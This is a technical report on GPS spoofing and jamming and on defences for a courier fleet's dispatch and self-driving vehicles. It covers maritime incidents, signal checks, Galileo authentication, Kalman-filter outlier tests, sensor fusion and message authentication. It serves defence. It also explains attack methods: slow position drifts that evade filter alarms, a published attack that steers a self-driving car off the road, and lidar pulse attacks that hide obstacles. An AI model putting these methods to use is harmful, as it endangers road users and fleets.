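GPS interference also occurs far from any war. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) describe how seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach reported GPS outages by radio late on 29 January 2026. Aircraft reported similar trouble, and one container ship's AIS track showed it moving at more than 100 knots. The interference ended within an hour, and every ship reached port safely. The minutes of the local harbour safety committee list a GPS test as the "likely cause". Haley and Goward think the most probable source is a test at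 the Point Mugu military range, but they aren't certain. The U.S. Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, so a fleet operator in the area could have known about this one in advance.

### Accidents and intended targets

The container ship MSC Antonia, 304 metres long, ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the salvage took more than five weeks and puts the damage at millions of dollars. The ship's AIS positions had jumped repeatedly before the grounding, once to a point about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The day before the ship ran aground, British maritime authorities had passed on reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that analysts at two tracking companies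 blamed interference. Raymaker and colleagues add evidence from January 2025, when a bulk carrier and at least 11 other ships near Port Sudan jumped onto straight false tracks. The latitude of those tracks matched that of MSC Antonia's false track to the fifth decimal place, or to within about a metre.

MSC Antonia was therefore very likely receiving false signals. It is less certain that they caused the grounding, because AIS data cannot show what the crew was steering by or whether anyone compared the display with the radar. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the shipping company had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause. The role of interference in other accidents is also uncertain. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, at a total cost of nearly $100 million. Experts suspect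 that interference contributed to the collision of two tankers, Adalynn and Front Eagle, off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, but Hunt reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that Front Eagle's operator called it a "navigational" incident.

Few of the affected ships seem to have been the intended targets. Hunt explains that armed forces jam and spoof signals to throw drones and missiles off course, and commercial ships nearby receive the same signals. Off Gaza, Raymaker and colleagues found ships displaced to an airport in Jordan, a position unlikely to fool a ship's crew. The ships in a typical zone flew the flags of 30 states, so they are unlikely to have agreed to falsify their own reports. By contrast, the tanker Hyperion reported false positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal ones, and the researchers conclude that it was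 probably hiding its movements to evade sanctions.

A courier company can apply the same reasoning to its vans. If the reported positions of a dozen vans in one district jump at the same time, the likely cause is regional interference. If only one van's position jumps, its receiver may be faulty, the driver may be hiding a detour, or a thief may be aboard. Raymaker and colleagues set aside anomalies that affected only one ship because they were looking for regional interference, but a courier company cannot ignore an anomaly in a single van, since it could indicate theft.

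These incidents involved much cruder interference, over much larger areas, than the attack Yang and colleagues modelled, in which separate devices misdirect vehicles at chosen intersections. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter 10 to 100 metres above the ground can reach ships 26 to 64 kilometres away. A transmitter on a hill could cover most of a city, although buildings would block its signal in some streets.

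### Checks on the signals themselves

A receiver can first check each satellite's signal strength relative to the background noise, which it already measures. A jammer lowers this ratio for all satellites at once, whereas a building blocks only some of them. Counterfeit signals may be implausibly strong, or all equally strong even though real satellites are at different heights in the sky. During the Long Beach disturbance, fixed reference stations on land recorded abnormal signal-to-noise ratios. This check catches jamming and crude spoofing, but a careful attacker can match the power of the real signals. It also produces false alarms, since a van entering an underground car park loses every satellite too.

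A signal's direction of arrival is harder to fake. If two antennas stand a distance d apart, a signal travels d·cos θ further to one than to the other, where θ is the angle between its path and the line joining them. For the main civil GPS signal, which has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, antennas about 10 centimetres apart are enough to measure the difference. Signals from real satellites arrive at different angles because the satellites are spread across the sky, while a single transmitter gives the same angle for every satellite it imitates, even when it rebroadcasts genuine signals. An array of several antennas can also block signals from the transmitter's direction and keep using the real satellites, which none of the other checks can do.

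An attacker can defeat a direction check by using several transmitters in different places, but this takes more equipment and careful timing. In streets, reflections from buildings also make the angles harder to measure. The main obstacle for a courier company is that each van needs a new antenna array. These arrays used to be on the United States Munitions List, which restricts exports of military equipment. Hansen and Skalski (2026), in *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, describe their removal from the list as a "fast-lane" to civil use and point to products already on sale.

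The third check uses the clock error b, which the receiver calculates along with its position. An ordinary receiver's clock may gain or lose up to about a microsecond each second, but it does so steadily. If b suddenly changes by a thousandth of a second, the signals have changed. Comparing the satellite date and time with the mobile phone network's exposes larger errors. Faragher warns that spoofers can transmit times far in the future or past, which makes some equipment aboard ships stop working. A dispatcher that keeps whichever report from a van has the latest time stamp has a similar weakness, because one report dated next year would block the genuine ones that follow.

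The clock check misses a rebroadcast with a very short delay, because a change of a microsecond is within the clock's normal drift. It is also weak just after the receiver is switched on or loses its signals, because it has no recent value of b for comparison.

A receiver that uses several satellite systems can calculate one position from GPS and another from Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS or China's BeiDou. If only GPS is false, the two positions will differ. In practice, interference often makes this comparison impossible. Researchers quoted by GeoGarage (2025) found that real interference systems typically imitate GPS and jam all the others, because imitating every system at once is complex and costly. heise online's *Study* describes the same combination in measurements taken from a ship in the Baltic. A receiver that then continues with GPS alone is relying on the false signal. It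 should instead treat the loss of every other system, while GPS stays strong, as an alarm.

### Impossible movements

The dispatcher can check a van's reported movements without adding equipment to the van. If vans report every 10 seconds and never exceed 130 kilometres an hour, no van can move more than about 360 metres between reports, so a sudden jump to an airport 20 kilometres away fails the check. But a false position that drifts away from the true one at only 5 metres a second will be 3 kilometres off after ten minutes without breaking the limit. Catching such a slow drift takes other sensors, which the next section covers.

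The thresholds used for ships would be too loose to be useful in a city. An error of 5 kilometres could cover a courier's whole journey, and a van would finish two jobs in half an hour. A much tighter limit would catch smaller errors, but it would also raise false alarms, because signals reflected from buildings can shift a van's reported position by a few hundred metres. Requiring several reports in a row to fail, over perhaps a minute, would remove many of these false alarms.

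A speed limit can also miss false positions that stay still. In May 2026, about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots without changing position, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). The Georgia Tech limit of 60 knots would have let them through, but the test for positions on land would have caught them. The 30-knot limit in JMIC's March 2026 naval advisory would also have caught them, as would comparing the reported speed with the distance covered. A dispatcher can make that comparison for every van.

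False alarms can be rare. Raymaker and colleagues ran their tests on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing and flagged at most 0.8% of the ships in any port. The highest rate, in Hamburg, came from several ships sharing one identity number, so they appeared as one ship jumping between distant places. Two couriers logged in to the same van account would produce the same pattern.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

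Cryptography can show that a satellite message is genuine, but the usual method is poorly suited to signals broadcast to everyone. That method is a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message with a secret key. Checking a tag requires the same key as creating one, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) avoids this problem by publishing each key only after the messages it protects have arrived.

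1. Galileo's operators choose a random final key and apply a one-way function H to it again and again, so that each key produces the one before it: Kₙ₋₁ = H(Kₙ). A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The satellites use the keys in the opposite order. Someone who knows today's key can work out all the earlier ones, but not tomorrow's.
3. The receiver obtains an early key with a digital signature, and checks the signature with a public key downloaded from the European GNSS Service Centre. It needs no secret of its own.
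4. The satellites broadcast navigation data, followed by tags computed from that data with a key that is still secret. The receiver stores both.
5. About 30 seconds later, the satellites disclose the key. The receiver applies H to it and checks that the result leads back to a key it already trusts.
6. The receiver recomputes the tags with the disclosed key. If they match the stored ones, the data is genuine.

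The tags must arrive before Galileo publishes the key, because a forger cannot make valid tags while the key is still secret. The receiver therefore needs an independent clock accurate to within about 30 seconds. If an attacker could set that clock back far enough, the receiver would treat keys that Galileo had already published as still secret, and the attacker could use them to forge new tags.

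A successful check proves that the satellite's orbit and clock data came from Galileo unaltered. This secures sᵢ and the time of sending in the position equation, but not ρᵢ, which also depends on when the signal arrived. Rebroadcast signals pass the check because they contain genuine data with valid tags. The receiver then places the van at the rebroadcaster's antenna and reports that position as authenticated. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo, describes OSNMA as making spoofing harder without preventing it. An attacker can't predict the tags, so they can't prepare a complete false signal in advance and have to relay parts of the live one.

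OSNMA has operated since 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists receivers for timing equipment and vehicle tachographs, and a chip for small devices such as asset trackers. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU that needs a smart tachograph, which records driving times, must have one with OSNMA. City courier vans are generally too light to need a tachograph, so the courier company would have to choose a compatible receiver itself. Galileo's operators also plan to broadcast authentication for GPS navigation data.

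### Authenticating the distance as well

Two newer systems protect the ranging code, which the receiver uses to measure distance. One, Galileo's Signal Authentication Service, encrypts the code on a separate frequency. A server publishes extracts of that code online, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet disclosed. The receiver records the incoming signal, waits for the key, decrypts the extract and checks it against the recording. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and nearly all the satellites should carry the encrypted code by the end of 2026. The service is not yet open to users.

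The American counterpart is Chimera, short for Chips Message Robust Authentication. Cole and Shah (2026) explain how it works in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*. The satellite alters small pieces of its ranging code at points determined by a secret key, then discloses the key. A receiver that has stored the signal can then calculate where the alterations should be and check for them. A forger working from the public code wouldn't have known where to put them. The key arrives in the satellite's own message after some minutes in the slow version, or over the internet within seconds in the fast version. Scott (2025), in *Four Pillars of Modernization*, gives a figure of 6 seconds for the fast version.

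Chimera is still experimental for GPS users, so a fleet buying receivers now cannot count on it. It is among the tests planned for NTS-3, an American research satellite launched on 12 August 2025, and Cole and Shah say an adapted version has only been proposed for GPS. In April 2026, Hansen and Skalski, who work on GPS for the U.S. Department of Transportation, listed the department's task as developing requirements and a strategy for authentication.

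Neither system fully protects against rebroadcasting, because the retransmitted signal still carries the encrypted code or the hidden alterations. But it always arrives late, and the attacker has to keep the delay small enough to pass for ordinary clock drift. The better the receiver's clock, the shorter that delay has to be.

### Choosing checks for a courier fleet

The table shows what each check would cost the courier company and what the human dispatcher would see on the map if the check missed a false position.

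| Check | Cost | A missed attack on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power and quality | Software, if the receiver shares its measurements | A van leaves its route along plausible streets |
| Direction of arrival | A new antenna array on every van | The same, but only if the attacker uses several transmitters |
| Clock jumps | Software and a second source of time | Nearby vans gather at one point |
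| Agreement between constellations | Little with recent receivers; GPS-only ones need replacing | Vans in one district jump together to a false place |
| Impossible speeds | Software at the dispatcher | A van drifts slowly off course, or seems parked when it is moving |
| OSNMA | A compatible receiver; the service is free | Vans gather at the rebroadcaster's antenna, marked as authenticated |

The software checks are the obvious first step because they cost little and would catch the large position jumps seen in most recorded maritime cases. OSNMA makes sense when receivers are due for replacement. Antenna arrays are harder to justify for vans with human drivers, who can see which street they are on, than for self-driving vans, which steer by their estimated position.

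The dispatcher must also stop using positions that fail, or the checks will achieve nothing. If interference puts all 30 vans at the same point inside the city, they all seem equally close to every request, and the dispatcher is in effect choosing at random. Under the earlier assumptions, a job then takes up to 15 minutes on average, and the fleet only just keeps up. The result could be much worse if the point is an airport outside the city, because a dispatcher that rejects long pickups, as DiDi's does, would find no van close enough for any request. After an hour, about as long as the Long Beach disturbance lasted, 120 requests would be waiting, and the fleet would need about six and a half hours to clear them.

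## Combining sensors so that one false stream cannot steer a vehicle

Receiver checks and speed limits can miss a false position that drifts slowly. But a van measures its own movement with wheel sensors, gyroscopes (which measure turns) and accelerometers (which measure changes in speed), and counterfeit satellite signals don't affect these sensors. Sensor fusion can use the movement calculated from their readings, called odometry, to check satellite positions as well as smooth them.

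### Predict, compare, correct

Most fusion software for vehicles uses the Kalman filter. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found it in 14 of the 18 papers on fusion-based positioning that leading robotics conferences published in 2018 and 2019. The filter stores an estimate of the vehicle's position and a variance, the average squared error to expect in that estimate. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical error in metres. For a van on a straight street, the filter repeats three steps every second.

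1. Predict: the filter adds the distance measured by the wheels to its last estimate. Wheel measurements are imperfect, so it also increases the variance by a fixed amount, the process noise. Call the resulting variance P.
2. Compare: it subtracts the predicted position from the new GNSS position. The difference is the innovation, ν. Its variance is S = P + R, where R is the variance of the GNSS position.
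3. Correct: it moves the prediction towards the GNSS position by K·ν, where K = P/S is the gain. The variance falls to (1 − K)·P.

Between the second and third steps, the filter can test for outliers. It raises an alarm and discards the GNSS position if

ν²/S > threshold.

With normally distributed errors, a threshold of 6.63 produces a false alarm in 1% of tests.

Suppose the predicted variance is 1 m², the GNSS variance is 3 m² and the process noise is 0.25 m² per second. Then the innovation variance S is 4 m² and the gain K is 0.25. The correction reduces the variance to 0.75 m², and the next second's process noise brings it back to 1 m², so S and K stay the same every second. If the filter predicts that the van is 110 metres along the street and the GNSS reading is 114 metres, the innovation ν is 4 metres and ν²/S is 4. The test rejects any innovation above 5.15 metres, so it accepts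 this reading, and the new estimate is 111 metres.

A sudden jump of 50 metres gives ν²/S = 625, far over the threshold. The filter also quickly detects the drift of 5 metres a second that did not trigger the dispatcher's speed limit, because by the second reading the innovation averages at least 8.75 metres.

Rejecting false positions works only for a while. Without corrections, the variance grows by 0.25 m² every second, and the limit widens with it. After about 25 minutes of rejections, a false position 50 metres off would pass the test. The gain would by then be 0.99, so the estimate would jump almost all the way to it. The system should therefore enter a fallback mode after a long run of rejections, well before that point.

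### A drift too slow for the alarm

If an attacker shifts the GNSS position by only 0.25 metres a second, the filter corrects its estimate each second by a quarter of the innovation. Once the innovation averages 1 metre, the correction averages 0.25 metres, and the estimate moves as fast as the false position. This 1-metre average is hard to detect because innovations normally have a standard deviation of 2 metres. It raises the alarm rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 4 alarms to 8 in 400 seconds. After 400 seconds, the false position is 100 metres from the true one, and the filter's estimate is about 99 metres off.

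The test fails because it compares each new position with a prediction that earlier false positions have already shifted. Averaging the differences between the two (the innovations) over several minutes would expose this particular drift. But Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, found that a cumulative test was weak against more elaborate attacks that also corrupt the prediction.

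A better comparison uses odometry that has never been corrected with GNSS positions. The van's computer subtracts the distance measured by the wheels from the distance between an old GNSS position and the latest one. After T seconds, the drift has added 0.25·T metres to this difference. Without an attack, the difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.25·T + 6), because the wheel errors add up and each of the two GNSS positions contributes a variance of 3.

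| Period compared | Gap caused by the drift | Standard deviation without an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 m | 2.5 m | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | 15 m | 4.6 m | 3.3 |
| 400 seconds | 100 m | 10.3 m | 9.7 |

A gap of nearly ten standard deviations is overwhelming evidence. An attacker who knows about the comparison can make the position drift more slowly, but keeping the gap below three standard deviations limits the shift to about 31 metres in 400 seconds, or 90 metres in an hour. An error of that size would hardly affect a dispatcher's choice between vans, but it would be dangerous in a van that steers by its estimated position.

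The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the odometry and that its errors tend to cancel out. Real odometry can have a steady bias. If the computer's value for the wheel radius is 2.5% wrong, the gap for a van travelling at 10 metres a second grows by 0.25 metres a second, exactly as it does in the attack. The company can measure this bias on days without interference and correct for it. It should also expect a larger standard deviation than the table gives, because GNSS errors near tall buildings often last for many seconds. None of this helps if the attacker can also falsify the wheel readings to match the false GNSS positions, because there is then no gap to detect.

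### GNSS spoofing against a self-driving system

A self-driving car usually also estimates its position by matching lidar scans against a stored map. Many engineers expected this to defeat GNSS spoofing. Shen and colleagues tested the idea on the fusion software in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Its Kalman filter combines satellite positions, lidar positions, and readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes. Lidar positions arrive five times as often as satellite positions, so they can pull the estimate back after each false satellite position. The software's reported accuracy is 5.4 centimetres.

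The team first searched for the largest error that ten seconds of spoofing could cause. With artificial data free of sensor noise, it was 7.6 centimetres. In a real four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, the error still stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to push a car off a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows, but in 14% it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially.

Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurs when the lidar position or the filter's estimate is uncertain. In the notation above, P is then large, so the gain for the satellite position is large too. Once the false positions have moved the estimate far enough, the filter rejects the genuine lidar positions as outliers.

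An attacker cannot see when the filter is uncertain, so in the attack the team designed, a following vehicle first applies a small, constant offset and watches whether the target strays within its lane. If it does, the attacker increases the offset. On the Apollo recording, the full attack forced the car off the road from 98% of starting points, while neither stage alone succeeded from more than about 14%.

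On six recordings, including five from a Korean driving dataset, attacks lasting up to two minutes pushed the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points and into the oncoming lane from at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. These rates come from the best attack settings for each recording, found by trying many combinations. A real attacker would have to choose settings beforehand. Settings learned from other recordings gave average success rates of 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively.

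Even those rates depend on demanding conditions. The attacker must control the receiver's reported position without lowering its apparent quality, so the receiver checks must already have failed. The attacker must also track the target to within centimetres. When the team tripled the expected errors in the false positions, success fell to 84.3% for off-road attacks and 74.2% for wrong-way attacks. The target must stay in its lane using only its estimated position.

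The team tested the attack on recordings and in a simulator, not on a real vehicle. In the simulator, cars running the complete Apollo software hit a road barrier and a stop sign. Apollo was the only production-grade fusion software available for testing, so the results do not show how vulnerable other companies' vehicles are. They do disprove the claim that fusion alone always stops GNSS spoofing. For a courier fleet, the attack matters only if the vans drive themselves. A human driver would not follow a 2-metre map error into oncoming traffic, and the error would not change which jobs a dispatcher assigns.

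### References that the attacker has not touched

Lane markings provide an independent check on sideways errors. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used a camera to measure a vehicle's position in its lane and compared this with the fused position. The fusion software did not use the camera's lane measurements, so corrupting the software left them intact. On recorded drives, the method detected every attack before the vehicle reached a lane boundary and raised no false alarms. In tests on a self-driving chassis the size of a real car, the chassis stopped in its lane when the defence was on, but left the lane when it was off, and the researchers had to stop it by hand.

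The lack of lane markings at many junctions mattered little for the known attack. Of 1,813 attack starting points in the recordings, only 15 led to success on an unmarked stretch. A more serious limitation is that the study excluded simultaneous attacks on positioning and lane detection. The method also measures only sideways errors, so it would miss a false position that drifts along the street, as in the courier example.

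Roadside units can expose errors in both directions. These fixed radio stations broadcast location data that passing vehicles can use to calculate their own positions. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a vehicle between two units updates its last roadside position using measurements of its own motion, and a learned detector compares the result with the satellite position. After an alarm, the system stops using GPS and corrects the fused estimate with the roadside data. The correction is needed because the fused estimate may already be wrong by then, and switching off GPS does not repair it. In tests with simulated and real data, including the attack on Apollo, the correction greatly reduced position errors.

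A courier company cannot build and secure such a network along the roads, but it already knows some van positions independently. A van in its loading bay is at the depot, and a van whose driver has just scanned a parcel at a customer's door is probably at that address. At each of these moments, the company can restart the odometry comparison from a trustworthy position, as long as the scan comes from a device that the attacker does not control.

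Landmarks can serve the same purpose on the road. Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation*, combined odometry and a street map with a camera system that recognised junctions. The system corrected the accumulated error at each junction. In field tests with deliberately degraded satellite signals, this reduced position errors by 85% compared with satellite navigation alone.

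### Detectors trained on driving data

A fixed threshold works better for a van on a straight street than for a van that brakes, turns and passes under trees. Several teams have therefore trained detectors to recognise normal disagreement between satellite positions and vehicle motion. Rahman and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far a vehicle had moved, using data from its speedometer, accelerometers and gyroscopes. They compared these predictions with the satellite positions on drives around a university campus in Alabama and identified spoofing with 97.3% accuracy. The attacks included the slow drifts that innovation tests tend to miss.

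In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) published recordings from a self-driving test vehicle under real GPS spoofing. Their detector combines a physical model of steering and tyre forces with machine learning. It achieved F1 scores of up to 94.4% on the real recordings and 97.1% in simulation. F1 balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of attack readings that the detector catches.

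Two detectors from 2026 use the same recordings and show how much results depend on the test. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, August 2026) describes a detector that examines the ten most recent readings. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, from the same team in September 2026, describes one that also keeps a running total of suspicious evidence. The team trained both on the largest set of recordings, then tested them on an unused part of that set, on drives at a new location with some tree cover, and on one continuous drive with two attacks.

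| Test | August: false alarms | August: missed | September: false alarms | September: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused part of the training set | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 15.2% |
| New location | 12.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Continuous drive | 3.2% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 17.0% |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings flagged as attacks, and the miss rate is the share of attack readings that go undetected. Each detector performed well on the familiar recordings but raised false alarms on about one in eight normal readings elsewhere. A courier company would need to test a detector on its own streets before relying on it.

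The September detector's running total follows a simple rule:

aₜ = max(0, ρ·aₜ₋₁ + qₜ).

Here qₜ measures how far the current disagreement exceeds its normal level, and ρ, which is at most 1, determines how quickly old evidence fades. A single noisy reading soon loses its effect, while a small but persistent excess builds up. Removing the running total reduced the share of attack readings detected from 85% to 12% and raised the average delay before an alarm from 3.5 to 166 seconds. This supports the point from the courier example that slow drifts become visible only over time.

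Evidence is mixed on whether learned detectors outperform a conventional filter. Abrar and colleagues reported a 56.5% improvement in detection time over an existing detector that used an extended Kalman filter, a version for vehicles that turn. But on the continuous drive in the September study, the filter-based detector caught both attacks after an average of 25.5 seconds with no false alarms, while the learned detector took 35 seconds and raised two false alarms. Two attacks are too few to settle the question, but the result justifies keeping the conventional filter as a comparison.

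Even a low error rate can produce many alarms. At one reading a second over a ten-hour day, a false alarm rate of 0.27% gives about 97 false alarms per van, or 2,900 across the fleet of 30. If an attacker spoofed one van for an hour that day, the detector would correctly flag about 3,050 spoofed readings. Nearly half of the day's alarms would then be false, and on days without an attack all of them would be. False alarms often come in clusters, so a human dispatcher should see one alert per episode, showing how long the disagreement has lasted and how large it is.

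### False and hidden objects

An attacker can falsify lidar data with a laser. Lidar calculates distances from the time its own laser pulses take to return, and the sensor can mistake the attacker's pulses for these echoes. An injection attack uses such pulses to add a nonexistent object to the scan. A removal attack hides a real object, such as a parked car, by overwhelming its echoes.

Newer lidars have made injection harder. Some fire at randomly varied times, so an attacker can no longer time false pulses to draw a chosen shape. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which apparently marks the sensor's own light with a particular interval between two pulses. Manufacturers added fingerprinting mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also rejects many false pulses. As *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes, removal attacks remain possible because a rapid stream of pulses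 does not need to match the sensor's timing. Some pulses can also match the fingerprint by chance. Longer fingerprints would be harder to match, but the extra pulses would raise the laser power, which must stay low enough to be safe for eyes.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic tests so far. In earlier physical experiments, the target vehicle moved at no more than about 5 kilometres an hour relative to the attacker, and the range was at most 15 metres. This team built roadside equipment that could track a lidar from 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The team's removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the braking distance at that speed.

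A second version of the attack used knowledge of the target lidar's scan timing to overcome fingerprinting. On three commercial lidars, it removed more than 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The team also injected more than 1,000 false points at 60 kilometres an hour, but that method requires an older lidar with predictable timing.

The tests at 60 kilometres an hour measured the effect on the sensor and on object detection. To see how a vehicle would respond, the team used one running Autoware.ai, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized obstacle and hit it. According to Sato and colleagues, they ran the removal tests with this vehicle at 5 kilometres an hour, at night, on a closed private road. The experiments therefore show that the sensor attack works at city speeds, but they demonstrated a collision only at walking pace.

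Other research suggests that fixing the laser pulses alone will not be enough. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated lidar output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that rapid-pulse attacks leave a scan of nearly random points, from which software cannot recover the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform the sensor receives, before the sensor reduces it to points.

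False lidar data can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on the self-positioning of a lidar-equipped robot over a long journey. The method identifies places where matching scans to a map is most vulnerable. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, errors in lidar positioning reach the final position estimate when the fusion relies mainly on lidar. Warehouse robots that navigate indoors by lidar have no satellite position to compare against, so odometry and fixed markers are the natural checks.

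Cameras have different weaknesses. Bright light can blind them, and altered road surfaces or signs can mislead the software that interprets their images. Attacks that work on one product may not work on another. According to a daily.dev summary of research into commercial traffic-sign recognition, some attacks worked every time on a particular function but did not generalise. One reason was that commercial systems store signs they have already detected, which many academic experiments had not accounted for.

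A vehicle with both lidar and cameras needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses a real obstacle with probability m and reports a nonexistent one with probability f, and that their errors are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses real ones with probability m² but stops needlessly with probability about 2f. If it brakes only when both sensors report one, the probability of a needless stop falls to f², but the probability of missing a real obstacle rises to about 2m.

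An attacker who controls one of two sensors can halt a van with a false object if the van brakes on either sensor's report, or cause a collision by hiding a real object if it brakes only when both agree. Stopping unnecessarily is usually the safer error, but it lets an attacker disrupt deliveries. The courier fleet needs about 26 of its 30 vans, so halting five with false obstacles would make the queue grow.

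### When an extra sensor adds no protection

Using two sensors reduces the risk of false data only to the extent that their failures are independent. If each gives false readings on 1% of days and the causes are unrelated, both fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If half of each sensor's bad days have a shared cause, both fail together on at least 0.5% of days, or 50 times as often. For example, heavy rain can degrade a lidar and a camera at once, and an outdated map can cause errors in every method that matches measurements to it. A second GPS receiver in a van helps if one breaks, but both will pick up the same counterfeit signals.

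An attacker can also target two sensors. Both of the 2026 detectors assume that the motion sensors are not under attack. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers can disturb some gyroscopes and accelerometers with sound at their resonant frequency. Making those readings agree with a chosen false GNSS track is harder than disrupting them, but disruption may still be enough if the vehicle responds by ignoring the motion sensors and relying on GNSS alone.

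With three or more sensors, a vehicle can use a majority vote to help identify a false stream as well as detect it. But if an attacker controls two of three sensors and makes their readings agree, the vote rejects the uncompromised one. Fang and colleagues point out that methods that assume most sensors are uncompromised can perform very badly when the number of compromised sensors is unknown. Their alternative uses earlier data that passed its checks to predict what an uncompromised sensor should report now, and discards sensors whose readings do not fit. In experiments, it performed almost as well as a system that had a list of the attacked sensors, but its predictions need uncompromised data to start from.

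Comparing sensors offers the least protection when an attacker controls the computer that compares them. Abrar and colleagues describe how researchers reprogrammed a chip in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and could then send arbitrary messages over the car's internal network. Software with that access could falsify the wheel speeds to match a false position. Many courier vans are easier targets because their positions come from the driver's phone. The phone's satellite receiver and accelerometers are separate sensors, but a modified phone can falsify both.

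False data can be a recording of real data. Someone who recorded all of van 21's sensor streams on Tuesday could replay them on Thursday with new time stamps. The wheel speeds, turns and satellite positions would agree because they came from a real journey. Fang and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors in general can accept any trajectory that would be possible under normal conditions. To detect the replay, the dispatcher would need evidence from outside the van, such as a customer's report that nobody had arrived.

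## Authenticating and encrypting messages between vehicles and the dispatcher

Even if a van calculates its position correctly, someone may alter the report before it reaches the dispatcher. In the electric rental fleet that Samaddar and Easwaran model, customers collect a car at one charging station and may leave it at any other. The operator has no drivers to move the cars, so it adjusts fares to influence where customers pick them up and drop them off. If altered reports make three distant cars seem close to a station, the server overestimates the supply there and may not steer other cars there.

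### Checking each report against the road map

Samaddar and Easwaran's defence starts with a road map on the server, which holds each road's speed limit, its junctions and a point for every metre of its length. When a report arrives, the server matches the position to the nearest road and measures d, the distance the car must have driven since its last report. If the car has turned into another road, d runs through the junction that joins the two. The server then calculates an error value:

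E = d / (speed limit × time since the last report).

At a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a car can cover 13.9 metres in a second. E is the distance the car reports moving in that second divided by this maximum, so a move of 10 metres gives 0.72 and a move of 400 metres gives about 29. Any value above 1 raises an alarm, as does a position that matches no road or lies on a road not connected to the previous one.

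The researchers tested the check on 380 simulated trips of up to ten minutes on Singapore's roads, with one report a second. E never exceeded 1 without an attack, but it did so immediately when they altered the positions.

On real streets, the checks would produce false alarms because drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit and satellite positions are usually a few metres off. With one report a second, a car driving at exactly the limit would fail about half the checks. Less frequent reports reduce this problem, but a courier van that reports every 10 seconds can travel 139 metres and pass two junctions between reports, and the published procedure allows for only one.

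Like the dispatcher's speed limit, the check misses gradual alterations. The alterations in the simulation must have been large, since they all immediately pushed E above 1. If an attacker made a parked car appear to drive away along real streets at 40 kilometres an hour, E would stay at 0.8.

### Authenticating after an alarm, or always

After an alarm, the server tells the car to add a message authentication code, or tag, to its next 10 reports. The car sends all other reports without a tag. Samaddar and Easwaran argue that authenticating every report would slow the network and prevent the system from growing.

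Their own measurements suggest otherwise. Computing a tag took about 0.3 milliseconds, and the tag lengthened a report from 120 to 250 bytes, still below their 350-byte limit for one transmission. If all 30 courier vans reported every second, the tags would add 3.9 kilobytes of data across the fleet and about 9 milliseconds of computing on the server each second. The extra data would matter more for thousands of cars sharing one radio channel, but a shorter tag would reduce it. The 130 extra bytes probably come from writing a 64-byte tag as text, and 32 bytes would be ample.

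Waiting for an alarm has worse drawbacks. A gradual alteration never triggers one. After a sudden alteration, ten reports cover only ten seconds, and then the attacker can start again. The server also uses the suspicious position as the starting point for its next check, so a false track that continues smoothly from the jump looks normal.

In the paper's description, the vehicle computes the tag from only its identity and secret key, so the tag is the same in every report and an attacker can change the position without changing the tag. Tagging the entire content of every report closes all these gaps with little overhead. The map check is still worth running because it can catch positions that were already wrong when the vehicle sent them.

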